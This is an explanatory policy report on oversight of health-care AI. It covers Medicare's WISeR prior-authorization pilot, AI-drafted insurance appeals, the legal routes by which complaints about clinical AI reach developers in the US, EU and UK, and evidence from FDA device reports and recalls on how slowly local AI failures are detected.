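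In Ohio, Innovaccer had missed two deadlines to open its online portal, and in February CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payment. About a month before the launch, the company had warned CMS that its software was not fully tested and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This at least meant the unfinished software would not cause wrong denials. Doctors still complained in March of long waits, and some described patients in tears from pain.

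Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter attributed its problems to a compressed start and said they had not affected clinical reviews. In June, CMS also ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing required turnaround times, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

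Most of the action concerned delays, missing letters and broken portals, which doctors can easily notice and CMS can easily measure. CMS had asked about Virtix's pattern of denials in March, but the plan it ordered in June was about speed. According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. In Texas, by contrast, officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt.

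The difference could mean that Virtix was wrongly refusing patients in Washington, but it could also reflect a different mix of services or weaker requests from doctors. Because each state has only one company, CMS cannot tell from the totals whether the reviewer is faulty or the state is unusual. To find out, CMS would need to give the same sample of requests to several companies, or have its own experts check a random selection. It could use the complaints to decide where to look first.

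They also contain little about AI. Doctors could see that an answer was late or that a letter was blank, but not what the software had concluded about their patient or whether it had influenced the reviewer. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics doubt the clinician's review safeguards enough against automation bias. Records of how often reviewers disagree with the AI would help to test whether it does.

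As of early December 2026, the WISeR pilot is still running. In July, an attempt to repeal it failed in the Senate on a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot in place. That law expires on 11 December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and House Democrats have made blocking WISeR one of their first priorities, according to Legal 500's *5 Things To Know About Healthcare Policy After The Midterms* (2026).

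### When AI writes the appeal

Patients and doctors now have AI too. Someone can give a chatbot a denial letter and get a draft appeal in minutes, and services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health specialise in this. If appeals become much easier to write, people will probably file more of them, including some they would previously have thought too weak to be worth the effort.

This could make the statistics far more informative. The range of possible error rates in the nursing facility example is 82 percentage points wide because people left 82% of denials unappealed. If they appealed 90% of denials and won 40% of those appeals, the overturn rate would be less than half what it is now, but the share of denials that were wrong would have to be between 36% and 46%. Anyone looking only at the overturn rate might think insurers had improved, even if they had made the same decisions.

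The quality of appeals could also fall as their number rises. At present, a doctor who spends an hour on a letter shows real confidence in the case, and that signal is lost when a chatbot can write the letter in two minutes. The chatbot may also cite a study that does not exist or overstate how ill the patient is. Insurers that receive thousands of polished letters may use AI to answer them, and the outcome might then depend on whose software was more persuasive. An insurer trying to find faults in its own system would do better to extract the specific facts in dispute, such as a test result that the first review missed, and check them against the medical record.

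The services that write appeals could also gather evidence about denials. Staff at a service with users across the country could notice that an insurer had begun refusing the same drug to users in different states in the same month, perhaps after a software update.

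## How does a complaint about clinical AI reach its developer?

A nurse who doubts an AI output usually cannot fix it, and her complaint reaches the developer only if several people in turn choose to pass it on. Laws in the United States, the EU and the UK require hospitals and developers to report some faults, mainly when the tool is a medical device and a patient was seriously harmed or could have been. Whether most other complaints reach the developer depends on hospital policy, contracts and goodwill.

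In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a sepsis score from an outside developer. One ward buys a bedside blood analyser that reports lactate, a substance that often rises in sepsis, in milligrams per decilitre. The model is designed for millimoles per litre, so it treats a normal result of 9 mg/dL (about 1 mmol/L) as a life-threatening 9 mmol/L. A nurse notices high scores for patients who are sitting up and eating lunch. Other wards use the main laboratory and don't have this problem, but any hospital that connects the same analyser in the same way could have it too.

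### From the ward to the informatics team

The nurse can call the IT help desk, file an incident report or go directly to the informatics team, which configures the hospital's clinical software. Her employer may expect her to report the problem, but the law generally doesn't require it if nobody has been harmed.

If she files a help desk ticket, it will probably describe a computer problem and may leave out the patients, while an incident report will describe the patients but may not mention the software. The help desk may also not know who is responsible for the score, just as the panel at Mayo Clinic did not recognise one of the hospital's own alerts.

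For *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (2024), Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues interviewed 15 clinicians and 10 electronic record system staff at three Sydney hospitals about errors linked to the system, such as choosing the wrong dose from a menu. The interviewees said frontline clinicians found most of these errors. An informatics pharmacist said "you don't have anything that can alert you" and that the job depended on clinicians reporting problems from the wards.

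The informatics staff had other ways to find errors. They ran a monthly report of pharmacists' interventions and checked it for signs of software problems. They also found errors when investigating harm to patients or testing new features. While building a cancer module, for example, a project team discovered that chemotherapy prescriptions did not display every necessary part of the order.

The study was about record software, not AI. An informatics pharmacist at each hospital suggested the first participants, so they may have known more than most staff about how to report a problem. Kinlay and colleagues also cite earlier research at two hospitals in which staff had detected only 13% of 493 system-related errors before the researchers found them.

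When a report arrives, the informatics team must work out whether the software or the user caused the problem. One pharmacist described checking whether a problem was consistent across the whole facility; if it was, it definitely needed attention. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a team that relied on it could dismiss a localised failure. In the lactate example, hospital-wide scores would look normal, so the team might decide that nurses on one ward were using the system incorrectly and offer them training, a remedy the Sydney staff described.

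### What the developer needs to reproduce the fault

An informatics team that takes the complaint seriously still has to give the developer enough detail to reproduce the fault. If the team reports only that "the sepsis score is too high on Ward 6", the developer will probably enter a test patient with lactate in the right units, get a sensible score and close the ticket.

A useful report needs the software and model versions, since hospitals may run different versions and the developer may update the system before anyone investigates. It also needs the inputs exactly as the model received them, with their units, codes and times. The nurse's screen might show a lactate of 9 mg/dL, which is normal, while the model received only the number 9. A summary such as "potassium normal" would have left out the word "hemolyzed" that set off Boston's digoxin alert. The inputs have to come from the moment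 of the prediction, because laboratories sometimes correct results later.

The developer also needs to know the site's alert threshold, how the hospital matched its data codes to the model's inputs, and any recent changes to equipment or workflow. For a generative tool, the report should include the full prompt and any documents the tool retrieved. The developer may have to run the prompt many times, because the tool can give different answers to it.

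A nurse can explain why the score seems wrong for this patient, but she cannot supply most of this information. The software could attach the rest automatically when she presses a feedback button. The attachment would include medical data, so the hospital would need a secure way to send it. American privacy law generally lets a hospital share such data with a contractor under a suitable agreement, but a cautious employee might still delete details the developer needs.

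### What device law requires

The strongest reporting duties come from medical device law. The table shows the main ones for device manufacturers and, in the United States, for hospitals.

| Who must report | What triggers the duty | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A device may have contributed to a death | The manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 10 working days |
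| US hospital | A device may have contributed to a serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| US manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | The FDA | Usually 30 days |
| EU manufacturer | A serious incident, including one that might have led to death or serious harm | The national authority | 15 days, or less for deaths and public health threats |
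| Manufacturer selling in Great Britain | A serious incident | The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | 15 days, or less for deaths and public health threats |

The American rules don't ensure that a complaint like the nurse's reaches the manufacturer. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if it has harmed nobody, but the hospital, which is likely to notice it first, doesn't have to tell the manufacturer unless a patient dies or is seriously injured. If the hospital treats the false alarms as a nuisance, the manufacturer may not learn of the fault, and its duty to report may never arise. Doctors' offices don't have to report even deaths or serious injuries. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily to the FDA.

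An American device manufacturer must record every complaint it receives, even one made by telephone. The record must include the complainant's details, the nature of the complaint and any device identifier, which for software can include the version. The rule does not specifically require the manufacturer to record the model's inputs or the hospital's settings.

### Tools outside device law

Many AI tools in American health care are not legally devices. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software for administrative work, including the processing of insurance claims, from the definition of a device. It also excludes decision support that meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exclusion. Developers of AI scribes generally treat them as documentation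 tools rather than devices.

It isn't always clear whether a tool counts as a medical device. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software that detects sepsis and alerts clinicians is a device. Yet hospitals had used sepsis scores for years before April 2024, when the agency authorised what the developer called the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to some other decision support software. A hospital may therefore be unsure whether it must report a fault in a score it uses every day.

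If the tool is not a device, none of the American device duties apply, even if the tool contributes to a death. Other laws, such as a state's rules on serious events in hospitals, might still require a report, but it would normally go to a state agency and not to the developer.

### The federal rule on feedback

Separate federal rules cover the record systems in which many of these tools run. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and 99% of American hospitals had a certified one in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified systems to let users give electronic feedback on some decision support.

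According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), the feedback record must contain at least the intervention, the action the user took, any comment, the user, the date and the location. The location could help a hospital notice that complaints come mainly from one ward. But the minimum record leaves out the software version, the inputs and the settings, so the developer might be unable to reproduce the fault.

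In the vendor Ontada's instructions, *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*, users open a help menu, choose the feedback option and fill in a form. Staff with permission can view the results in a report. Having to find the form in a help menu will probably discourage busy nurses. *Decision Support Intervention* (2024), from the vendor CPSI, describes a dashboard that counts how often alerts fired and how often users acknowledged or commented on them.

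The rule also doesn't require anyone to read the feedback or send it to the company that built the tool. The system must let users chosen by the hospital export the feedback in a machine-readable format.

HTI-1 requires this feedback function only for "evidence-based" decision support, which broadly means tools that apply set clinical rules. Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress* reports that ONC proposed requiring it for all decision support but dropped predictive tools from the final version. The requirement would probably have covered the Boston alerts, but it would not cover a machine-learning sepsis score. This seems backwards, since examples of errors matter most for models that have no written logic to check.

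For predictive tools, HTI-1 instead required 31 items of information, often called a model card. They included the developer's name and contact details, the tool's known limitations, and how often it is updated by the developer. A hospital would at least know where to send a complaint. But ONC's *Decision support interventions* states that a record-system company does not have to fill in this information for another company's tool that it does not supply. A nurse who sees such a tool's score in the record system may reasonably assume that the record-system company made the tool.

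ONC's HTI-5 rule, published in late October 2026 and effective 28 December, ends the requirements for model cards and for developers' risk management of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule keeps the feedback function for evidence-based tools. ONC reasoned partly that most clinicians did not engage with the model card information. That may be true, but an informatics team could need a contact address or a list of known limitations only once, when something goes wrong.

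The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, but Legal 500 reports that commenters expected some of the removed features to return as paid extras.

### Voluntary reports in the United States

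In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It encourages hospitals to report safety events involving AI confidentially to independent bodies, such as patient safety organisations, which collect reports under legal protection. These reports could cover AI scribes as well as devices. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation.

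The guidance calls for "blinded" reports, which conceal who sent them. This should make hospitals more willing to report, because they have less reason to fear a lawsuit or bad publicity. But it could make a localised failure harder to fix. A developer who hears that an unnamed hospital has had false sepsis alarms cannot ask which analyser it uses. A patient safety organisation could solve this by passing questions and answers between the developer and the hospital without naming the hospital. The hospital could also complain directly to the developer.

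### The EU's overlapping duties

Under the EU's device law, manufacturers have most of the duty to report. The law tells member states to encourage clinicians and patients to report, and some countries, including Germany, require professional users to do so. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. Unusually, this duty covers complaints too minor to report individually. It is less useful for detecting local failures if the manufacturer looks only at its total number of complaints.

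Article 26 of the AI Act will also require deployers to monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, send information to the provider, the Act's usual term for the developer. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may put people's health at risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it. This could oblige a hospital to pass on the nurse's complaint before anyone is harmed.

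If deployers identify a serious incident, they must tell the provider "immediately". The European Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This would help preserve the version that produced the fault.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from deployers. The Commission was going to require a standard template for providers' monitoring plans. The digital omnibus dropped that requirement, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, according to the European Union. This gives providers flexibility, but a hospital with tools from 20 companies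 may have to report in 20 formats.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that an incident can qualify even if the system contributed only indirectly. For example, an AI system might misread a scan and lead a doctor to choose a harmful treatment.

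For medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. Physical harm remains covered by device law. Some localised failures could fall under both. If a device missed cancers mainly in one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to report the missed cancers under device law and possible discrimination under the AI Act. The authorities would need to connect the two reports to see the whole problem.

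The omnibus postponed Article 26 and the other main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026 but, as with Article 86, it is unclear whether any system yet counts as high-risk.

As of July 2026, the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act, and only a few countries had formally notified it of a contact point for the authorities that enforce the Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). For now, a European hospital with a complaint about an AI device should use the existing system for medical devices.

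### The UK's Yellow Card scheme

In the UK, anyone can report a problem with a medical device, including software and AI, through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA can ask the manufacturer to investigate, so a complaint can reach the developer even if hospital staff do nothing with it. Reporting is voluntary for patients and most clinicians. In June 2025, new rules in Great Britain shortened the usual deadline for manufacturers to report a serious incident.

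The NHS in England also has safety standards for health software that is not a medical device. These require both the developer and the organisation deploying the software to keep a hazard log and manage safety incidents. An AI scribe could therefore fall within a formal safety process even if its developer has no duties under medical device rules.

The rules may change again. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. Its call for evidence covered how to keep patients safe as AI systems change after sale and how to divide responsibility between companies, health organisations and individuals. Requiring hospitals to tell developers about faults before anyone is harmed would be a useful addition.

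### Contracts that limit sharing

Hospitals can also learn about faults from each other, but their contracts may limit what they can say. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described contracts for American health software that shifted liability to clinicians and stopped customers from openly discussing faults. A hospital with such a contract might report a bug to the vendor but not be allowed to show other customers a screenshot of it.

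Federal certification rules have restricted these clauses since 2020. A company that sells certified record systems generally cannot stop its customers from discussing the software's usability, its security or their experiences with it. It also cannot stop them from reporting hazards to government agencies, accreditation bodies or patient safety organisations. The company can still protect some confidential material, such as the parts of the software that users don't see. The rules don't apply to developers whose products are outside the certification programme, which can include companies that sell stand-alone image readers or prediction tools for insurers.

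A good contract could do much of what the law does not. It could require the developer to identify the version behind each output, announce updates in advance, respond to complaints by a deadline and warn the hospital about faults found elsewhere. It could also let the hospital share its own test results. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small rural hospital will often have to accept the standard contract, and it may also have the fewest staff to find faults itself.

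### Whether anyone has to warn other hospitals

Some rules require developers to warn other customers, but mostly after the developer has decided to correct a product. If an EU device manufacturer takes corrective action for safety reasons, it must send a notice to the device's users without delay. Great Britain has similar rules. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA about a correction made to reduce a risk to health. The FDA expects the manufacturer to notify affected customers and can order it to do so in serious cases.

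Article 20 of the AI Act will require providers that correct a non-compliant high-risk system to inform its deployers where applicable. It will apply from the same postponed dates as Article 26. The omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Article 20 for devices where device law gives equivalent protection. No general federal rule requires developers of American tools outside device law to warn other customers.

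The lactate fault could easily fall outside these duties, even if the score is a device. The developer might say that its model works as specified and that the hospital connected the analyser incorrectly. The hospital would then convert the units, and the developer would close the ticket. Because the product wasn't corrected, there might be no duty to notify anyone, and the next hospital to buy the analyser could make the same mistake. The developer could prevent this by making the model reject results without a unit, or by sending every customer a short warning.

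Similar faults recur. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) analyses a hypothetical death based on a real American case. In the scenario, a drug database has a separate category for medicines that block both alpha and beta receptors. An engineer wrongly assumes that these medicines are also listed as beta blockers, so the software recommends a beta blocker to a patient who already takes one. The Boston clinician who wrote "He is on beta blocker!" had found almost the same fault, so two teams had apparently made the same mistake about how a database classified drugs.

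## Do official device reports show where AI is failing?

The Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database holds the device reports that American law requires from manufacturers and hospitals, along with voluntary ones. The FDA publishes the last ten years of reports and updates them monthly, according to its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. A hospital that doubts its sepsis score would probably learn little from searching MAUDE for the same trouble at other hospitals, because most AI devices have no reports and the published reports don't name the hospital.

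### A few products account for most reports

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used the FDA's list of AI devices to link 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 cleared devices. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory cultures accounts for 319 of the reports, and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app accounts for 275. Even if each of the other 349 reports concerned a different device, more than half of the 823 devices would have no reports.

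The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure does not fit the paper's breakdown by product type, in which the four most-reported types account for 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are concentrated, but perhaps no more so than those for devices without AI.

A product may have many reports because it is popular or because its manufacturer is unusually conscientious about reporting, not necessarily because it is bad. MAUDE does not record how often a product is used. Many of the glucose monitor's reports describe user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A hospital monitoring platform has only two reports, but both describe silent failures that somebody happened to notice, in which emergency alerts never reached the intended recipients.

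Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an earlier analysis of 266 MAUDE reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2021. Actual harm was described in 16% of the reports, and 184 reports concerned a single model of mammography machine. Most of the 266 reports described trouble capturing data, often for mechanical reasons, such as a scan that stopped midway. Only 25 reports, or 9%, mainly concerned an error by the algorithm.

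Problems with how people used the devices made up 7% of the 266 reports, but they were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm. In five cases, a home heart monitor reported a normal rhythm while its user was having a heart attack, which the monitor was not designed to detect. One of these users put off seeking help because of the result.

The earlier analysis left out blood glucose meters because their approvals did not indicate that the meters themselves used machine learning. Babic and colleagues included one because it was on the FDA's list, and it accounted for 29% of the reports they analyzed. Researchers therefore disagree about which reports concern AI devices, even before they ask whether the AI caused the problem.

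### The missing location

In the public data, all 943 reports on AI devices lack the location of the event, as do about 90% of reports on medical devices in general. The date of the event is missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports overall.

Suppose MAUDE contains ten reports of false alarms from the same sepsis score. If all ten came from one hospital, the cause is probably local, such as the new lactate analyser in the earlier example. If they came from ten hospitals, the fault is more likely to be in the product. Without locations, readers of the public file can't tell these cases apart. They would also need dates to tell whether the alarms began after an update.

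The location field on the FDA's form records a type of place, such as a hospital or a home, so filling it in would not identify the hospital. That information goes elsewhere on the form. Federal rules require a hospital that files a report to give its facility number, address and a contact person, according to the official online text at eCFR.

The FDA holds details that the public file lacks, because it must delete anything identifying the reporter or the facility before it releases a report (FDA, *MDR Data Files*). It can disclose a reporting hospital's identity only to the device's manufacturer, to certain parts of the federal government or in an enforcement case (Code of Federal Regulations, *What information from the reports do we disclose to the public?*). The FDA and the manufacturer could therefore check whether reports cluster at one hospital, but other hospitals and independent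 researchers could not.

The FDA might be able to keep hospitals anonymous but give each one a random code in the public file, so that anyone could see when several reports came from the same hospital. A small hospital with an unusual device might still be easy to identify.

Even the FDA's own records may be patchy. Manufacturers sent 241 of the 266 reports in the earlier analysis, while hospitals and other facilities sent 11. Manufacturers can report only what they know, which may be very little. In one report on the glucose monitor, the company said it did not have enough information to investigate and that the user had refused to troubleshoot the problem.

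### Categories designed for broken equipment

MAUDE sorts reports into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. About 91% of reports on AI devices are classed as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, which suits problems like a cracked probe or a scanner that won't start.

Reports about individual patients work badly for predictions because one patient's outcome rarely shows whether the probability was wrong, as with sepsis scores. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. The device is miscalibrated, but nobody could discover this from a report about one patient.

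Poor performance in one population is harder still to report, because the device may be well calibrated on average. The paper gives the example of a skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so flags more harmless moles in paler patients. A dermatologist who dismisses one of these false alarms has seen no breakdown or injury, and may not realise that her paler patients get more of them. If clinicians find a tool unhelpful, they may ignore it, and MAUDE will have no record of the problem.

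Even when people report an event, its category can be misleading. Only two of the 943 reports are classed as deaths. Both involve users of the glucose monitor, and neither indicates that the monitor was to blame. In one report classed as an injury, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient, who later developed serious chest pain. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, so changing the software might not prevent a repeat.

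Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. They also want manufacturers to assess performance in different demographic groups. These reports could reveal faults that no single patient's case can show. Babic and colleagues concede, however, that patient populations may change without the manufacturer knowing, so a hospital might have to tell the manufacturer before it can report the change.

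### Most recalled devices had no public report

If reports gave early warning of faults, recalled devices should usually have reports. In the United States, a recall can mean removing a product from use or correcting it, for example with a software update. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), at a median of 458 days after authorisation.

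The researchers looked for each device in MAUDE and in the safety notices on regulators' websites in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither MAUDE nor the European notices. The public may not have had early warning about all of the other 21. Manufacturers issue the European notices to announce corrective action, so a notice may just announce the same recall in Europe. MAUDE had no report for 29 of the 43 devices.

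*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in an overlapping set of 691 devices. Of the 40 that manufacturers had recalled, 26 had no report in MAUDE.

People may have complained about a device even if it was recalled without a public report. A hospital may have privately told the manufacturer about a problem too minor to require a public report. The manufacturer may also have found the fault in its own tests. In either case, the recall could be a sign that the system was working well, because someone fixed the fault before it caused serious harm.

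The researchers may also have missed some reports. Ren and colleagues searched by device and manufacturer names, and the FDA warns in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* that variations in these names affect the results. Lin and colleagues matched devices by clearance number, which many reports lack. The two methods found no MAUDE report for similar shares of recalled devices, 67% and 65%, but both could have missed the same reports.

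Counts of recalled devices vary as well. Healthcare Brew (2025) describes a research letter that found 182 recall events involving 60 AI devices by November 2024. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices. They searched for recalls in the same month but included only devices cleared by July 2023.

### The case that reports do give warning

Although most recalled devices had no MAUDE report, devices with a report were much more likely to be recalled. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 38.9% of devices with reports and 4.0% of those without. The contrast is similar in the table above, which groups devices by whether they appeared in MAUDE (26.9% against 3.4%).

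Some complaints clearly came before a recall. One recall description in Lin's list cites complaints about a compromised chamber that might delay results. Public data can also give advance warning of recalls for medical devices in general. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* describes a program that used such data to predict recalls three, six and 12 months ahead.

The researchers who built that program had reported repeated safety problems with catheters to the manufacturers and the FDA. As far as they knew, the FDA only acknowledged their reports in writing, but manufacturers made some of the changes they suggested. Complaining directly to the manufacturer may therefore be at least as useful for getting a fault fixed as reporting it to MAUDE.

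The link between reports and recalls has other possible explanations. Neither Ren's study nor Lin's establishes that the reports came before the recalls, and news of a recall may prompt people to report problems. A widely used device also tends to attract more reports and give its manufacturer more chances to find a fault. Hardware may increase both recalls and reports. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1% of stand-alone software products. Devices with moving parts probably attract more reports too, as the mammography machine did.

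Recalls also seem to involve different faults from the ones that are hardest to find. In Lin's study, 75% of recalls involved software issues, such as a program that might bring up another patient when a clinician compared scans. The study gives an example of a recall for each of the 40 devices, and none mentions a fault confined to one hospital or patient group, though brief descriptions might leave this out. Still, the evidence that reports lead to recalls mostly concerns products that were faulty wherever people used them.

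### How much harm staff report

A hospital's report to the FDA normally depends on someone there noticing the problem and recording it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* provides the best available estimate of how often this happens for patient harm in general. It estimated that incident reporting systems captured 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. For 61% of the events, staff did not think there was anything to report. Staff also failed to report the other 25%, although they commonly reported events of that kind.

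*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a newer HHS OIG study from July 2025, used a broader measure. It checked whether hospitals' incident reports or other surveillance systems had captured harm to patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 35% of the events and missed 49%, and the investigators could not determine whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Reviews of medical records and real-time monitoring had flagged most of the captured events, so the 35% is not evidence that staff report more than they did in 2008.

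Few of the captured events led to changes. Investigators had enough information on 48 of them. Hospitals had looked into 17 of these and made improvements after 11. Hospitals were also no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm, so they do not reliably capture even serious events.

Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside bodies. Of the 94 events they had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15. They reported five of those and chose to report seven others, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Known outside reports covered these 12 events, or about one in 22 of all those in the study. The rules on reporting device problems did not apply to these events, so the figure does not measure how many device faults reach the FDA.

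Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that reports of harm don't show how often people used the systems and rarely separate the AI's contribution from other causes. There also seems to be no published analysis from 2025 or 2026 of how often AI appears in hospitals' own incident reports.

Staff probably report less than 14% of AI-related harm, because it can be harder to notice than a patient's fall. A patient whose cancer a model missed may not learn of it for a year, and may be at another hospital by then. To report the AI's part, someone would have to find the old scan, recognise the error and know that software had helped to read it.

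## How many reports does it take to detect a failure at one site?

Hospital staff may report only a few percent of an AI tool's errors. Those reports could still expose a local fault, because a hospital where the tool is failing should send more reports than other hospitals. The number of patients harmed before the fault is detected depends mainly on the reporting rate, the share of errors that someone reports.

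### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Fifty hospitals each use the same AI tool 1,000 times a month. The tool makes a harmful error in 1% of uses at 49 of them and in 4% at the fiftieth, perhaps because of a bad data connection. Staff at every hospital report 5% of these errors.

An ordinary hospital has ten errors a month and sends one report every two months on average. The failing hospital has 40 errors a month and sends two reports. The national total rises only from 25 reports a month to 26.5, which random variation can easily hide. Someone who watched only the total would need about two and a half years to have a 50% chance of noticing the rise, even with a lenient test.

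Comparing the hospitals with each other is much faster, but some of the 50 will have unusually many reports by chance. If an analyst accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm at each hospital, two or three hospitals without a failure would be flagged. To keep the risk of any false alarm to about 5%, the analyst can divide 5% by 50 and investigate only counts that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times (*p* below 0.001).

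Over five months, an ordinary hospital would send 2.5 reports on average. The test would detect a failure if a hospital sent at least ten reports, with nine falling just short. The failing hospital would send ten on average, so it would have about an even chance of being detected. By then it would have had about 200 errors, 150 more than an ordinary hospital. A 90% chance of detection would take nine months, by which time the failing hospital would have had 360 errors.

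| Share of errors that staff report | Reports a month from an ordinary hospital | Reports a month from the failing hospital | Time to an even chance of detection | Errors at the failing hospital by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% everywhere | 0.5 | 2 | 5 months | 200 |
| 1% everywhere | 0.1 | 0.4 | 25 months | 1,000 |
| 5%, but 2.5% at the failing hospital | 0.5 | 1 | 26 months | 1,040 |
| 5%, but 1.25% at the failing hospital | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | No limit |

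In the last row, the failing hospital has four times the usual error rate, but its staff are only a quarter as likely as usual to report each error, so the hospital looks normal however long the analyst waits.

Detecting a failure takes about as many errors at a small hospital as at a large one, but the small hospital takes longer to accumulate them. If the failing hospital used the tool only 100 times a month, it would take more than four years to reach a 50% chance of detection.

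One report is sometimes enough, as with the Boston complaint about a potassium level. The number of reports matters most for faults that a single case rarely reveals, such as risk scores that are somewhat too low.

### Whether such low reporting rates are realistic

Studies of other hospital errors suggest that reporting rates of 1% to 5% are plausible. An audit of records at two Sydney teaching hospitals found 539 prescribing errors that were likely to harm patients, of which staff had reported 1.3% (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, *What are incident reports telling us?*). At two Australian children's hospitals, staff reported 1.1% of potentially serious prescribing errors (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, *Paediatric medication incident reporting*). At 14 Dutch hospitals, 18 of 498 adverse events, or 3.6%, appeared in a staff report, patient complaint or legal claim (Christiaans-Dingelhoff,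 Smits and colleagues, 2011, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*).

In Sydney, staff noticed only 22% of the 539 prescribing errors and reported about one in 17 of those. If they had reported every error they noticed, the reporting rate would have been 22%. At that rate, the failing hospital in the invented example would have an even chance of detection after about 45 errors instead of 200.

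Encouraging staff to report could therefore help a lot, but it would not help with the 78% of errors that they missed. At the children's hospitals, observers recorded 2,883 errors in giving medicines, 144 of which harmed a child, and none had an incident report. If a failure is completely silent, the reporting rate is zero, so no number of errors would be enough to detect it through reports.

### Testing reports as they arrive

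The analyst's job is harder in practice than in the invented example, where the analyst knows how many reports an ordinary hospital sends and tests once, five months after the fault began. Nobody knows in advance when a fault will begin, so a real analyst has to keep checking.

Repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test are misleading because each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. If that risk is 5% for a single check, it rises to about 19% over ten evenly spaced checks on accumulating data. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

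*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that avoids this problem. It uses reports about a single system, and each report states the group or groups the reporter belongs to, such as women over 65. The paper also suggests grouping people by the batch of medicine they received. For clinical AI, the equivalent would be grouping them by hospital or software version.

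For each group, the analyst compares its share of the reports with its share of the system's users. The analyst starts from the null hypothesis that the group's share of reports is less than β times its share of users, and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. The analyst chooses β. Setting it at 2, for example, means looking for groups whose share of reports is more than twice their share of users.

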